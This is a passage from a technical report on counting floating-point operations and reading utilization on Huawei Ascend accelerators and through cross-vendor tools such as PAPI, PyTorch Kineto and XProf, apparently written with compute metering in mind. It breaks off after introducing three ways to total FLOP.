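The profiler for Huawei's Ascend accelerators reports how many floating-point operations the matrix unit did, which Intel's tools for Gaudi don't. Huawei doesn't explain where this number comes from, but the same output file contains the cycle counts and matrix shapes needed to check it. The tools for continuous monitoring report only percentages, and Huawei warns that one utilization reading is meaningless while the profiler is running.

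### Inside the AI Core

An Ascend chip does most of its arithmetic in a few dozen AI Cores. In the original design, each core has a Cube unit that multiplies matrices, a Vector unit that applies one instruction to many numbers at once, and a Scalar unit that handles addresses and program flow.

To multiply two matrices, a core copies pieces of both from main memory into a buffer called L1, and from there into two smaller buffers, L0A and L0B. The Cube multiplies the pieces and puts the results in a third small buffer, L0C. A unit called fixpipe then moves the finished results out. Huawei's *op_summary (Operator Details)*, which describes the profiler's main output file in version 9.0.0 of Huawei's software, lists separate times for the Cube and for each of these transfers. A programmer can therefore see whether the Cube is busy or waiting for data.

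Starting with the 910B, Huawei split the AI Core into AI Cube Cores and AI Vector Cores. Huawei's *PipeUtilization (Percentages of Time Taken by Compute Units and MTEs)* explains the resulting prefixes, which are "aic" for readings from a Cube core and "aiv" for readings from a Vector core.

Slides from an April tutorial by Huawei (2026) give peak rates of 256 trillion FLOP/s for the 2019 chip, 320 trillion for the 2022 chip and 800 trillion for the 2024 chip. These are evidently the original 910, the 910B and the 910C. For the 950, the 2026 generation, the slides show "X PFLOPS" instead of a number.

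Huawei's documentation mostly uses product names instead of chip names, which makes it harder to follow. Atlas A2 products contain the 910B and Atlas A3 products the 910C. The Atlas 350 card appears to contain a 950. The English page for version 9.0.0 lists four products, including the Atlas 350, that can record one group of cache readings. A Chinese page for the next version, *ProfilingAicoreMetrics*, has the same list but replaces the Atlas 350 with the Ascend 950PR and 950DT.

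### Choosing a metric group

CANN is Huawei's software for running programs on Ascend chips, the counterpart of AMD's ROCm. Huawei's MindStudio developer tools include msprof, which profiles whole programs, and msopprof, which examines a single operator, such as one matrix multiplication.

msprof users have to choose which group of AI Core metrics to record. CANN 9.1.0 beta 1 has eight groups, most of which cover memory traffic, cache use and conflicts between instructions. The two useful for measuring arithmetic are ArithmeticUtilization, which breaks down the work by number format and includes operation counts, and PipeUtilization, which gives the share of cycles that each part of the core spent executing instructions.

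The operation counts are easy to miss. For CANN 8.5.0, Huawei's *aclprofAicoreMetrics* describes ArithmeticUtilization as a set of six ratios and doesn't mention any counts, but Huawei's *ArithmeticUtilization (Time Consumptions and Percentages of Cube and Vector Instructions)* lists a count of Cube operations. Huawei's *Profile Data Collection* gives PipeUtilization as the default group for a diagnostic tool called asys, so someone who starts a recording without choosing a group might not get the counts.

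The user also chooses between two collection modes. In task-based mode, msprof writes a row for each task, which is usually one operator running on the chip. In sample-based mode, it writes readings for each core at regular intervals, whatever is running. Task-based rows are better for identifying which operator did the arithmetic, while sample-based readings are closer to what metering requires.

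Both modes can also run without the counters. If the user sets the task_time option to its lower level, l0, msprof still records when tasks ran, but the counter fields show "N/A".

### From Cube cycles to FLOP

In task-based mode, each row gives the operator's name, its duration, the shapes and number formats of its matrices, and the number of cores it used. If the user chose ArithmeticUtilization, the row also contains cube_fops, the number of floating-point operations "of the Cube type".

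For the 4,096-wide multiplication, cube_fops should be about 137 billion if a multiply-add counts as two operations, or 69 billion if it counts as one. Huawei doesn't specify which convention it uses, whether the count includes padding, or whether 8-bit integer operations count as "floating-point". But a user can calculate 2 × M × N × K from the shapes in the same row and compare it with the count, without the program's source code.

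A second route to the FLOP uses cycles:

Cube FLOP = total cycles × Cube ratio × FLOP per Cube cycle

Total cycles are the sum over all cores that worked on the task. The Cube ratio, which Huawei calls mac_ratio, is the share of these cycles that went to Cube instructions.

The file doesn't include the last factor. The original 910's Cube multiplies two 16 × 16 blocks of 16-bit numbers per cycle, which is 8,192 FLOP. With 32 cores at 1,000 MHz, that comes to 262 trillion FLOP/s, close to the 256 trillion in Huawei's slides. The clock speed is realistic because sample output in Huawei's *Prometheus Metrics API* shows eight chips of this type running at 1,000 MHz.

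Suppose the 4,096-wide multiplication takes 20,971,520 cycles in total and the Cube ratio is 80%. The Cube units then worked for 16,777,216 cycles. Multiplying that by 8,192 FLOP per cycle gives 137,438,953,472 FLOP, which is the correct count. A real reading would probably be somewhat higher, because the Cube units may spend some of those cycles starting up or waiting.

The calculation is harder when a program mixes number formats. ArithmeticUtilization has separate ratios for 16-bit floating point (fp16) and 8-bit integers (int8), so a user can multiply each ratio by that format's number of operations per cycle. It has none for bfloat16 or 32-bit numbers. The fp16 ratio may include bfloat16, since both formats have 16 bits, but a user would have to run a bfloat16 multiplication to find out.

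msprof may itself calculate cube_fops from these two ratios. In that case, the count would have the same errors as the calculation above and could miss any format that neither ratio covers. Running the same multiplication in fp16, bfloat16 and 32-bit floating point would test this. If cube_fops falls to zero for one format while the general Cube ratio stays high, the count omits that format.

### A Cube utilization that doesn't measure the Cube

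msprof also has a field called cube_utilization. According to Huawei, it shows whether the Cube's operations per unit of time reach the theoretical limit. But Huawei's formula is:

cube_utilization = total cycles / (clock frequency × number of cores × task duration)

Total cycles include every cycle that the cores spent on the task, even those when the Cube was idle. If the multiplication above takes 700 microseconds on 32 cores at 1,000 MHz, the cores have 22.4 million cycles available and use 21.0 million, so cube_utilization is 94%. It would still be 94% if the Cube were active for only a tenth of the 21.0 million cycles and idle for the rest, waiting for memory.

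Multiplying by the Cube ratio fixes the problem:

share of peak = cube_utilization × Cube ratio

This gives 94% × 80% = 75%. Dividing the FLOP by the time gives the same result, since 137 billion FLOP in 700 microseconds is 196 trillion per second, or 75% of 262 trillion. PipeUtilization contains both the 94% and the 80%, so a user who recorded only this group can still calculate the share of peak.

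The other 6% of available cycles were lost before or after the computation. Huawei's task duration includes the time taken to schedule the task and report that it has finished. These steps take up a larger share of short tasks, so a program made up of many small operators has a lower cube_utilization even if the cores work equally efficiently once they start.

Huawei warns that aicore_time, the theoretical time the cores spent on a task, is inaccurate if the clock frequency changes, for example when the chip slows down to limit power use. This is probably because msprof divides the cycle count by a fixed frequency. In the example, each core runs for 655,360 cycles. If the chip had slowed to 800 MHz, this would take 819 microseconds, but a tool that assumed 1,000 MHz would report 655. The FLOP count calculated from cycles would still be correct.

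### Rows that go missing

Adding up cube_fops over all rows should give the total for a recording, but msprof shows "N/A" for operators that run so long that their metrics become inaccurate. One possible cause is overflow, since a 32-bit register that counts cycles at 1,000 MHz returns to zero after 4.3 seconds. The missing values could be a large share of the total, because the longest operators may also do the most arithmetic. For these rows, one would have to calculate the operation count from the matrix shapes instead.

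Some matrix multiplications also appear under a different task type, so adding up only the AI_Core rows would miss them. On the 910B and 910C, CANN turns certain large multiplications into "MIX" operators, which use both Cube and Vector cores, and their task type changes from AI_Core to MIX_AIC. It does this if the inner dimension is greater than 1,000 and not "516-byte aligned", and the theoretical calculation time is above 50 microseconds.

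The figure of 516 is probably a misprint for 512, a power of two and a much more common unit in memory design. In a 16-bit format, the inner dimension of the 4,096-wide multiplication takes up 8,192 bytes, which is a multiple of 512 but not of 516. The multiplication would take about 430 microseconds at the 910B's peak, so the other two conditions hold. CANN would therefore convert it if the figure is really 516, but not if it is 512.

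### An MFU calculated from shapes

MindStudio can also calculate an MFU without using the Cube's counters, as Huawei's *operator_mfu* describes. When a program calls a supported PyTorch operator, host software calculates the FLOP count from the tensor shapes and saves it with the profile. An analysis tool later divides this count by the kernel's measured duration and by the chip's peak throughput for the number format.

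If the 4,096-wide multiplication takes 600 microseconds on a chip with a peak of 320 trillion FLOP/s, the chip achieves 229 trillion FLOP/s, an MFU of 72%.

Huawei's figure covers one kernel, while the usual MFU covers a whole training step, so time between kernels doesn't lower Huawei's figure. If such kernels filled only half of a step and the chip did no other useful arithmetic, the MFU for the step would be 36%. Huawei's figure should also include recomputation, unlike the standard MFU, because the program calls the same operators again.

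The tool covers only operators for which Huawei has registered a FLOP formula, including the common matrix multiplications and several kinds of attention. A programmer's own kernel would have no FLOP count. Even for supported operators, the tool leaves out smaller operations such as adding a bias or applying an activation function. If the analysis can't identify a kernel's number format, it uses the fp16 peak. For an 8-bit kernel on a chip whose 8-bit peak is twice its fp16 peak, the reported MFU would be double the correct value.

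An operator that launches several kernels could cause a larger error. Huawei describes matching each FLOP record to all the operator's kernels and then calculating an MFU for each kernel. Taken literally, this gives every kernel the operator's full FLOP count. Suppose the multiplication launches a second kernel that only rearranges data for 50 microseconds. The chip would appear to do 137 billion FLOP in that time, for an MFU of 859%. A programmer would notice that this MFU was wrong, but adding up the FLOP column would count the multiplication twice without any obvious sign of the error.

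### Recording a whole chip

msprof doesn't have to be attached to one program. Huawei's *Profiling the Ascend AI Processor System* gives a command that specifies a chip and a period, and then collects data on whatever the chip does during that time. The asys tool offers something similar. An administrator could therefore measure a chip without changing the users' programs, much as AMD's device counting allows.

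In sample-based mode, the profiler writes its results to a file called ai_core_utilization. Huawei's older Chinese documentation, for CANN 7.0, confirms that only this mode produces the file. In that version, users could set the sampling rate for memory readings from 1 to 100 times per second, with a default of 50.

The file's main percentage measures how long a core was occupied. Huawei's *ai_core_utilization (AI Core Instruction Proportion)*, for CANN 9.0.0, defines it as the cycles from a task's first instruction to the end of its last one, as a percentage of the period. If a task runs from 1 millisecond to 9 milliseconds in a 10-millisecond period, the core's utilization is 80%, even if the task spent most of that time waiting for data.

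According to Huawei, the user can choose a metric group in this mode too. With ArithmeticUtilization, the file should contain Cube operation counts for every period, and adding them up would give a running total of FLOP for the whole chip. This is the closest reading Huawei offers to a compute meter, but it would depend on someone starting the recording and keeping it running, and on cube_fops covering every number format.

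### npu-smi and the AI Core percentage

Huawei provides the command npu-smi, its counterpart to nvidia-smi, for continuous monitoring. Other software can get similar readings through DCMI, a programming interface to the driver.

npu-smi has a "watch" mode that prints power, temperature and the AI Core percentage repeatedly. Huawei's *查询指定芯片监测数据* ("querying monitoring data for a specified chip") describes this mode for the Atlas 200I A2, a module for small devices outside data centres. By default, the tool asks for new readings every second, and the user can choose any interval up to 100 seconds.

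The page defines the percentage only as "AI Core占用率", or AI Core occupancy, without giving a numerator, a denominator or a time window. The interval sets how often npu-smi takes a reading, not how much time each reading covers. If the chip calculates the percentage over the last second and npu-smi reads it every ten seconds, the readings leave out 90% of the running time. Reading every second would produce mostly overlapping measurements if the chip averages over ten seconds.

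The same definition may not apply to data-centre chips. According to skills.sh's community guide *npu-smi*, commands and output fields can differ between platforms and firmware versions. The guide's commands were tested on a 910B3 server with npu-smi version 25.5.1 on 27 March 2026.

Data centres usually collect the readings with a program called NPU Exporter. Huawei Cloud's *Comprehensive Monitoring of NPU Metrics*, updated in September 2025, lists 73 metrics, which the program collects through DCMI and a network tool. The utilization metric, which Huawei Cloud's *NPU Metrics* defines as the "AI Core usage" of the processor, in percent, is no better defined than in npu-smi.

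The exporter's sample output also shows that it reads the chips at different times. Successive timestamps for eight chips in one server are about 0.35 to 0.4 seconds apart, so a full round takes two and a half seconds. That hardly matters for a monthly average, but it makes the readings unsuitable for checking whether eight chips worked in sync.

| Percentage | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
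| Cube ratio in msprof | Cycles spent on Cube instructions | All cycles the cores spent on the task |
| cube_utilization in msprof | All cycles the cores spent on the task | Cycles available during the task |
| Utilization in sample-based mode | Cycles from a task's first instruction to its last | Cycles in the period |
| MFU in operator_mfu | FLOP from the matrix shapes | Peak FLOP during the kernel |
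| AI Core percentage in npu-smi | Not defined | Not defined |

Huawei's cloud service takes NPU readings once a minute. Huawei Cloud's *Using Cloud Eye to Monitor NPU Resources of Lite Server* lists separate percentages for AI Core usage, Vector Core usage and overall chip usage, but doesn't give a formula for calculating the overall figure from the other two. If it were a simple average, a chip with 100% AI Core usage and 0% Vector Core usage would show 50% overall.

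The data can also have gaps. The monitoring program stops itself if it uses too much of the server's resources, and Huawei Cloud warns that some readings may be lost when a user runs a stress test with a tool called Ascend-dmi. If an auditor found an hour of readings missing, these would be possible innocent explanations, but they might not be the true ones.

The metrics include the total numbers of single-bit and double-bit errors over the lifetime of the chip's memory. Huawei can evidently keep a running total of errors, so keeping a running total of Cube operations for a meter may not be very difficult technically.

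### Utilization has no meaning during profiling

Programs can also query CANN for a chip's utilization. Huawei's *aclrtGetDeviceUtilizationRate* documents a function that returns separate figures for the Cube, the Vector unit and the chip's built-in CPUs. The Cube figure would be more useful for a meter than npu-smi's percentage for the whole AI Core.

However, Huawei warns that when profiling is enabled, "the returned value has no meaning". An older version of the same page has the same warning, so this isn't a temporary fault in one release. A meter that used msprof to count operations therefore couldn't use this utilization reading as a cross-check. If the meter relied on the utilization reading instead, any user who started a profiler would make the reading useless, perhaps unintentionally.

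A meaningless value is worse than a missing one because it is harder to detect. On chips without a separate Vector unit, such as the original 910, the function returns −1 for that unit, which software can easily recognise. With profiling on, the value might be zero, the last valid reading or something else. Huawei doesn't specify whether the function also reports an error in that case. If it doesn't, a meter would have to find out separately whether a profiler was running.

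Huawei doesn't give a reason for the restriction. The most likely one is that the utilization function and the profiler share counters in the AI Core, and the profiler changes their settings while the utilization function still interprets them the old way. If npu-smi gets its percentage from the same counters, it would have the same problem. The npu-smi page for the Atlas 200I A2 doesn't mention profiling, which could mean that its reading stays valid or that nobody documented the limitation.

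A simple test of this would be to run a steady series of matrix multiplications, watch the npu-smi percentage for a minute, and then start msprof. If the percentage jumped or fell to zero while the multiplications continued at the same speed, npu-smi would have the same limitation.

The function also returns meaningless values on virtual instances, where several users share one chip, so a cloud company that rented out parts of its chips could not use it to measure those chips.

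### Fewer details on the 950

The 950 supports many more number formats than its predecessors, but its tools seem to give less detail about the arithmetic. Huawei's slides list eight floating-point formats, from 32-bit down to 4-bit, including Huawei's own HF32 and HiF8. The slides also show that the 950 adds SIMT execution, which GPUs use.

Huawei's *msopprof Profile Data* describes three sets of output fields. One set is probably for the 950, because it has a ratio for SIMT instructions on the Vector cores. This set has one Cube ratio for all floating-point formats and another for all integer formats, but no operation counts. It includes the number of Cube instructions but not the size of each one, which is needed to convert that number to FLOP.

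| Reading | 910B and 910C | 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Cube operation count in msprof | Yes | Yes, on the Atlas 350 |
| Vector operation count in msprof | Yes | No |
| Cube operation count in msopprof | Yes | Apparently not |
| Cube ratios by format in msopprof | fp16 and int8 | All floating point, all integer |

Huawei's msprof and msopprof tools seem to differ on the 950. Huawei says that the Atlas 350 lacks msprof's Vector operation count but makes no such exception for the Cube count. Either msprof can calculate a Cube count that msopprof leaves out, or Huawei forgot to mention the exception. Huawei warns that the fields vary by product and tells users to check the actual files.

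If the count works on the 950, knowing how msprof obtains it will matter even more. The number of operations in a Cube cycle can depend on the format, so total floating-point cycles alone wouldn't be enough to calculate the count. In msprof's task-based mode, each operator's row gives the format of its matrices, and another field shows whether the operator was allowed to use HF32. Each sample-based reading covers a period in which operators with different formats may have run.

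The documentation is also uneven for readers who don't know Chinese. The English pages for CANN 9.0.0 are detailed, but the page that names the 950PR and 950DT and the description of npu-smi's watch mode are in Chinese. NPU Exporter's page refers readers to separate manuals for each product for the driver functions behind its readings, so anyone who wants to know what "AI Core usage" means on a 910C would have to start with those manuals.

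### Other Chinese makers

Cambricon, one of the smaller Chinese makers, divides its tools much as Huawei does, with CNMon for monitoring and CNPerf for profiling. Kunlunxin, Moore Threads and MetaX also supply monitoring commands in the style of nvidia-smi. Although the output looks similar, a utilization percentage may not be defined the same way as Nvidia's.

Hygon may be easier to assess, because the software for its DCU accelerators derives from AMD's ROCm. If Hygon also kept AMD's hardware counters, the conversion to FLOP would be the same as on an AMD chip. But AMD's counters don't always measure the same thing on different AMD chips, so someone would have to check the conversion by running a multiplication with a known FLOP count on a DCU and reading the counter.

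## Cross-vendor monitoring software: PAPI, PyTorch Kineto and similar layers

Several software layers let a programmer take readings from different makers' chips through one interface. This saves a lot of work, but most of these layers don't make the readings comparable. PAPI passes on each maker's own counters in their original units, and PyTorch's profiler mainly produces timelines. PyTorch also has a FLOP figure that means nearly the same thing on every chip, but only because PyTorch calculates it from formulas rather than measuring it on the chip.

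### PAPI's native events

PAPI (Performance Application Programming Interface) is a library from the University of Tennessee for reading hardware counters. A program lists the events to count and calls PAPI_start, PAPI_read and PAPI_stop. PAPI passes these calls to "components", each of which translates them for one vendor's software.

*Advancements of PAPI for the exascale generation* (Jagode, Danalis and colleagues, 2025) describes two components each for AMD and Nvidia. For AMD, rocm reads counters and rocm_smi reads power, temperature and other telemetry. The Nvidia equivalents are cuda and nvml. A fifth component, intel_gpu, covers Intel's data-centre GPUs but not Gaudi. PAPI 7.2.0 added rocp_sdk, which uses AMD's newer ROCprofiler-SDK (Jagode, *Announcing PAPI 7.2.0 Release*, 2025). The PAPI team was also working with AMD SMI by February 2026.

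A native event is one that a component takes directly from the chip. AMD's SQ_INSTS_VALU_FMA_F32 and Nvidia's smsp__sass_thread_inst_executed_op_ffma_pred_on are native events for 32-bit multiply-adds on the vector units. A program can read either with PAPI_read, which returns an integer.

Suppose a million threads each do 100 multiply-adds, or 200 million FLOP in total. AMD's counter rises by one each time a wavefront of 64 threads executes an instruction, so it shows 1,562,500. Nvidia's event, as its name indicates, counts each thread's instructions separately, so it shows 100,000,000.

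The ratio between the two readings also depends on how many threads are active. If half of the threads in every group are switched off, the chip does only 100 million FLOP. AMD's reading stays at 1,562,500, but Nvidia's falls to 50,000,000 because "pred_on" restricts the count to threads that execute the instruction. Multiplying Nvidia's reading by 2 gives the correct FLOP in both cases, while multiplying AMD's by 128 does so only when all the threads are active.

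Percentages can differ even more. The Exascale Computing Project's *PAPI BOF Presentation* (2021) gives AMD's GPUBusy as 100 × GRBM_GUI_ACTIVE / GRBM_COUNT, the percentage of GPU cycles that are active. Its Nvidia example also compares active cycles with elapsed cycles. But if a tool averages the Nvidia ratio over 100 multiprocessors (Nvidia's counterpart to AMD's compute units), a small kernel that occupies only one of them gives 1%, while a similar kernel on an AMD chip could give 100%.

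According to PAPI's wiki, some of AMD's metrics are floating-point numbers, but PAPI's older rocm component returns them as integers that the user has to convert back. Each integer contains the bits of the original number, so a program that skipped the conversion would print a GPUBusy of 50% as about 4.6 quintillion.

Tools also have to decide how to report a counter that has many copies on one chip. PAPI 7.2.0 added a statistics qualifier for some events, including Nvidia's, that lets users choose between a sum and an average. On a chip with 100 multiprocessors, the two could differ by a factor of 100. Scalable Tools' *AMD GPU Counters Tool Integration via ROCProf SDK* (2024), notes from a workshop that included an AMD engineer, lists as an open question whether tools should show one total per counter or separate values for each part of the chip.

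### Presets, and how to derive one

PAPI also has preset events, which are standard names for things programmers often want to count. There are over 100 of them, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *PAPI Performance Application Programming Interface*. PAPI maps each preset to one or more native events. Smeds explains in *papi_presets(3)* that a preset may be available directly from the processor, calculated by PAPI from several counters, or unavailable.

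A preset for "matrix FLOP" would be very useful for a compute meter, but it wouldn't necessarily count the same thing on every platform. According to the PAPI source file that defines these standard events, they "may differ in their actual semantics" between platforms.

PAPI 7.2.0, released in June 2025, introduced the first presets for devices other than CPUs, starting with Nvidia's. Presets for Nvidia alone can let programmers use the same name across GPU generations. Comparing Nvidia with AMD would require a matching preset for AMD's chips and a check that both count the same thing.

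PAPI's developers have built the Counter Analysis Toolkit to check what native events count. It runs small programs with a known number of operations and records how all the native events respond. These checks are necessary because the names and descriptions of many events are, according to Jagode and colleagues, "unclear and sometimes misleading or wrong".

The method then looks for a combination of native events that gives the right answer for every test program. In matrix form, it solves:

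A × x = b

Each row of A contains the native readings for one program, b contains the known numbers of operations, and x contains the weights to find. Take a chip with one counter for additions and one for multiply-adds, each counting instructions for 64 threads. The first program runs 1,000 addition instructions and the second runs 1,000 multiply-add instructions:

| Test program | Addition counter | Multiply-add counter | Known FLOP |
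|---|---|---|---|
| Additions | 1,000 | 0 | 64,000 |
| Multiply-adds | 0 | 1,000 | 128,000 |

The solution is 64 for the addition counter and 128 for the other. These are the weights in AMD's own formula for vector FLOP.

If the chip had a single counter for both kinds of instruction, it would read 1,000 each time, and no weight could produce both answers. The least-squares weight is 96, which overstates the additions by 50% and understates the multiply-adds by 25%. Jagode and colleagues report that some Intel processors have this problem, and that some AMD processors don't distinguish single from double precision.

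So far, the toolkit's floating-point tests are mainly for CPUs. The version Jagode and colleagues describe has special vector instructions for x86, ARM and POWER processors. A version for accelerators would also need to test the matrix units with different shapes and number formats.

Defining such a metric takes substantial work even for one maker's chips. To estimate FLOP utilization on Nvidia GPUs, Pedersen and colleagues required a reading available on every generation, a rule for converting it to arithmetic throughput, and experiments showing where the conversion fails. PAPI's native events meet at most the first requirement, and only within each maker's product range.

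### Keeping the readings available

PAPI standardises some of the mechanics of reading counters. It offers two ways to read them on AMD and Intel GPUs, under different names. In AMD's "sampling" mode and Intel's "time-based" mode, a program can read the counters at any moment. In AMD's "intercept" mode and Intel's "kernel-based" mode, the readings cover one kernel and become available when it finishes.

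The time-based mode is better for a meter because recording kernels separately changes how the program runs. When recording this way, AMD's and Intel's software runs kernels one at a time, even if they could run simultaneously.

Jagode and colleagues tested the time-based mode on an Intel GPU by running a matrix multiplication four times and reading the counters every 200 milliseconds. The GPU-time counter rose by about 200 milliseconds between readings, as it should. This shows that PAPI can read a running total during a kernel, though they didn't check an operation count.

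PAPI also has to keep up with changes to the makers' interfaces. Nvidia's *CUPTI Event API* says that the Event API, an older way of reading counters, doesn't work on GPUs of compute capability 7.5 or higher and that Nvidia deprecated it in CUDA 12.8. PAPI's developers rewrote much of the cuda component so that the same PAPI calls work on old and new GPUs.

AMD users had a similar problem in September 2025. Kaufmann (2025) reported in *ROCm component with ROCm 7.0* that PAPI's new rocp_sdk component no longer compiled with AMD's latest software. The cause was a few changed type names. The developers had a fix under review the next day, and a day later Kaufmann reported that two basic utilities worked with it. A meter built on PAPI would benefit from such repairs but could still lose data if an operator updated the chip's software before updating PAPI.

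### TPUs and other chips without a PAPI component

None of the components in the 2025 paper or the 7.2.0 announcement is for TPUs, Trainium, Gaudi or Ascend. Jagode's invitation to a PAPI session in February 2026 mentions "early efforts" to support AI-focused architectures but doesn't name any such chips (*Invitation to participate in PAPI BoF*, 2026).

*PAPI Support for Specialized AI Architectures* (Tahmid and Jagode, 2025) attributes the difficulty of supporting specialised AI chips to their "lack of traditional hardware counters". TPUs did have counters, but outside users could not access thousands of them until Google opened them a few months later. Huawei's profiler also reports cycle counts, so PAPI could in principle have components for both TPUs and Huawei's chips.

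Tahmid and Jagode propose using software-defined events instead. A library keeps a count in an ordinary variable and gives PAPI the variable's address. For instance, a matrix multiplication library could add 2 × M × N × K to a variable at every call. Other programs could then read the variable through PAPI_read, as if it were a hardware counter.

They tested the idea on ordinary processors, where hardware counts were available for comparison. They ran HPL-MxP, a benchmark that uses several number formats, and compared counts of events that included memory traffic and 16-bit floating-point use. The software and hardware counts differed by 0.31% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.3%. Individual readings were less accurate than the average suggests, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the differences follow a bell curve, about a third of the readings were off by more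 than 5%.

A software-defined event can use the same unit on every chip, which PAPI's native events can't. But it counts only what the library's programmer chose to count. A user who wanted to hide computation could run a library that didn't update the count.

### Kineto's timelines

Kineto is the part of PyTorch's profiler that records activity on accelerators. On Nvidia GPUs, it receives records from CUPTI, Nvidia's profiling library. On AMD and Intel GPUs, it uses those companies' tracing libraries. Makers of other accelerators can write a plug-in.

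PyTorch's *Profiler Integration* (2025), last updated in July 2026, explains how a plug-in works. When PyTorch starts an operator, such as a matrix multiplication, Kineto assigns it a correlation ID. The chip's tracing library attaches this ID to the kernels the operator launches. After the recording, the plug-in gives Kineto each kernel's ID and its start and end times in microseconds. Kineto can then link each kernel to the line of Python that caused it.

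The guide calls for plug-ins to report times, IDs and links, but doesn't call for operation counts. Plug-ins don't have to report kernels either. PyTorch's example plug-in, for a simulated device called OpenReg, records only when the session began and ended. A new chip could therefore have a working Kineto plug-in that produces an empty timeline.

Kineto allows a fair comparison of how long two chips take to run the same operator, because a microsecond is the same on every chip. The timeline rows are harder to compare, because the same activity may appear in several rows for one chip, as it does for Gaudi 2's matrix engines, and in a single row for another.

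PyTorch also has an older timing method for devices without Kineto support. It places a marker in the chip's queue before and after each operator and measures the time between them. If an operator launches two 40-microsecond kernels with a 20-microsecond gap between them, the markers are about 100 microseconds apart, but Kineto's two kernel records add up to 80. Someone comparing two chips would have to check that PyTorch used the same method on both.

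Research tools that support several makers' chips have similar limits. *PASTA* (2026) presents a framework that passes events from Nvidia and AMD GPUs to the same analysis programs. On Nvidia GPUs, it can examine every machine instruction with NVBit, which adds overhead. On AMD GPUs, it captures memory, kernel and synchronization events through ROCprofiler-SDK. An analysis can therefore run on both only if it uses those three kinds of events and doesn't count individual instructions.

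### FLOP from PyTorch's with_flops option

PyTorch's profiler can add a FLOP figure to each operator if the user sets with_flops to True. It calculates the figure from the shapes of the operator's inputs. For a matrix multiplication, the result is 2 × M × N × K on both AMD and Nvidia GPUs.

The option covers only some operators. PyTorch's documentation mentions matrix multiplication and two-dimensional convolution, an operation common in image models. A user on PyTorch's forum tested twelve operators on 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, with PyTorch 2.5.1 and an Nvidia RTX 3090. The thread, *Issues on pytorch profiler FLOPs counting with with_flops=True*, reports these results:

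| Operators | FLOP reported for each |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 2,000,000,000 |
| Addition, multiplication of individual entries | 1,000,000 |
| Division, square root, exponential, tanh, atanh, sigmoid, sign, minimum, comparison | 0 |

The user found it strange that addition was counted and division was not. But these omissions hardly matter for large language models. Counting one operation per entry for each of the nine missing operators would add 9 million FLOP, less than 0.5% of the total in this test.

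The error would be much larger if an operator containing large matrix multiplications had no formula. Programmers often combine all the steps of attention into one "fused" operator. If with_flops had no formula for this operator, it would miss two thirds of the work in the earlier example of a model with a 100,000-token context.

A user could also easily calculate a meaningless FLOP rate from the times in the forum test. The test program found no GPU times, so it printed CPU times, which describe the host's work. The table lists about 1,010 microseconds for addition and 35 for multiplication, but an ordinary one-time delay on the host could explain most of this 29-fold difference.

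The with_flops total should include recomputation, because PyTorch calls the operators again and the profiler can apply the formulas again. It doesn't include padding inside the chip. For the operators it covers, the total is therefore the arithmetic the program requested, including repeats, which can be less than the hardware performed.

### XProf on other makers' chips

JAX and other frameworks use the PJRT interface to compile programs and run them on a chip. Google added a profiler extension to PJRT so that XProf can also collect data from other makers' chips. A chip maker supplies a plug-in that starts and stops the maker's own profiler and returns the recording in XProf's format.

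In slides for a May 2026 talk, Hundt and colleagues give Amazon's Trainium, Intel GPUs and AMD GPUs as examples of accelerators for this interface. Their examples don't include Gaudi or Ascend. They write in their paper's abstract that other makers have adopted the interface, but the slides don't show which plug-ins are finished and which are planned, or list the readings each chip supplies.

The common format lets XProf put events from different chips into similar tables and timelines, but it can't convert one chip's counters into another's. For example, even if a Trainium plug-in supplied every counter on the chip, Trainium would need a different formula from the one the Utilization Viewer uses for the TPU's matrix unit.

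XProf's compiler estimates may be easier to compare, because the cost model can assign the same FLOP count to two chips that run the same XLA operations. But the compiler can optimise a program differently for each chip, and a chip maker's own compiler may change the program again after XLA has made the estimate.

### Standard names for telemetry

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, works at a coarser level. As of 2025, its hardware conventions define the metric hw.gpu.utilization as the fraction of time a GPU spends on a task, which can be video encoding, video decoding or "general". A chip that ran one small kernel all day would therefore show a utilization of 1, even if its matrix unit was idle.

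The standard also can't prevent a program from reporting a different quantity as hw.gpu.utilization. If a monitoring program passed on the percentage that Gaudi's driver calculates from power, the value could be 0.5 for a card that had been busy the whole time.

Energy is less ambiguous. OpenTelemetry has a running total in joules, a unit that is the same on every chip but doesn't convert directly to FLOP.

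The Linux kernel has a standard format in which graphics drivers report how much each program uses a device. The main reading is the total time, in nanoseconds, that a part of the chip (an "engine") has spent on that program. AMD's and Intel's GPU drivers use this format. If the total for the compute engine rises by 5 billion nanoseconds over ten seconds, the program kept it busy for half of the time:

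utilization = increase in busy time / (elapsed time × number of engines)

The denominator needs the second factor because one name can refer to several identical engines. Four such engines can accumulate 40 seconds of busy time in 10 seconds of elapsed time.

This reading is cumulative, as a meter's would have to be, but it measures time rather than arithmetic. It is also tied to the program's connection to the device and disappears when the program closes that connection, so a monitoring tool that took readings once a minute could miss a program that ran for 50 seconds.

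Large operators can also build their own layer. Meta's asicmon gives monitoring software a common view of different accelerators. Engineers describe each new chip in a special language called Asimov, which cut the time needed to add a chip from months to weeks, according to a talk summary from @Scale (2022). A compute meter would need a similar description of every chip, including how to convert its readings to FLOP.

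| Layer | Chips supported | Kind of data | Is the meaning standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPI native events | AMD, Intel and Nvidia GPUs, among others | Counters and telemetry | No |
| PAPI presets | CPUs and, since 7.2.0, Nvidia GPUs | Counts based on native events | Partly, but details depend on the chip |
| Kineto | Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs, others through plug-ins | Timed events | Yes for units of time, no for what a row covers |
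| with_flops | Chips on which PyTorch runs supported operators | FLOP calculated from shapes | Yes, for those operators |
| PJRT profiler interface | TPUs, and other chips through plug-ins | Recordings in XProf's format | Only the format |
| OpenTelemetry | Any chip with suitable monitoring software | Utilization, energy and other telemetry | Loosely for utilization, yes for joules |
| Linux usage statistics | Devices whose drivers support them | Busy time per program | Yes for units of time, but engines differ |

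## Compiler estimates against operations counted at run time

XLA's cost model and PyTorch's formulas calculate FLOP from the tensor shapes in a program, while AMD's matrix counters record operations as the chip executes them. Both approaches give 137 billion FLOP for a single multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. For a whole model, they can differ by a few percent, or by a factor of 60 if the estimate mishandles a loop.

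There are three ways to arrive at a total:

static program estimate = sum of the FLOP of every operation in the program's text

execution-weighted estimate = sum of (FLOP per execution × observed executions)

runtime count = sum of (counter reading × FLOP per counted event)

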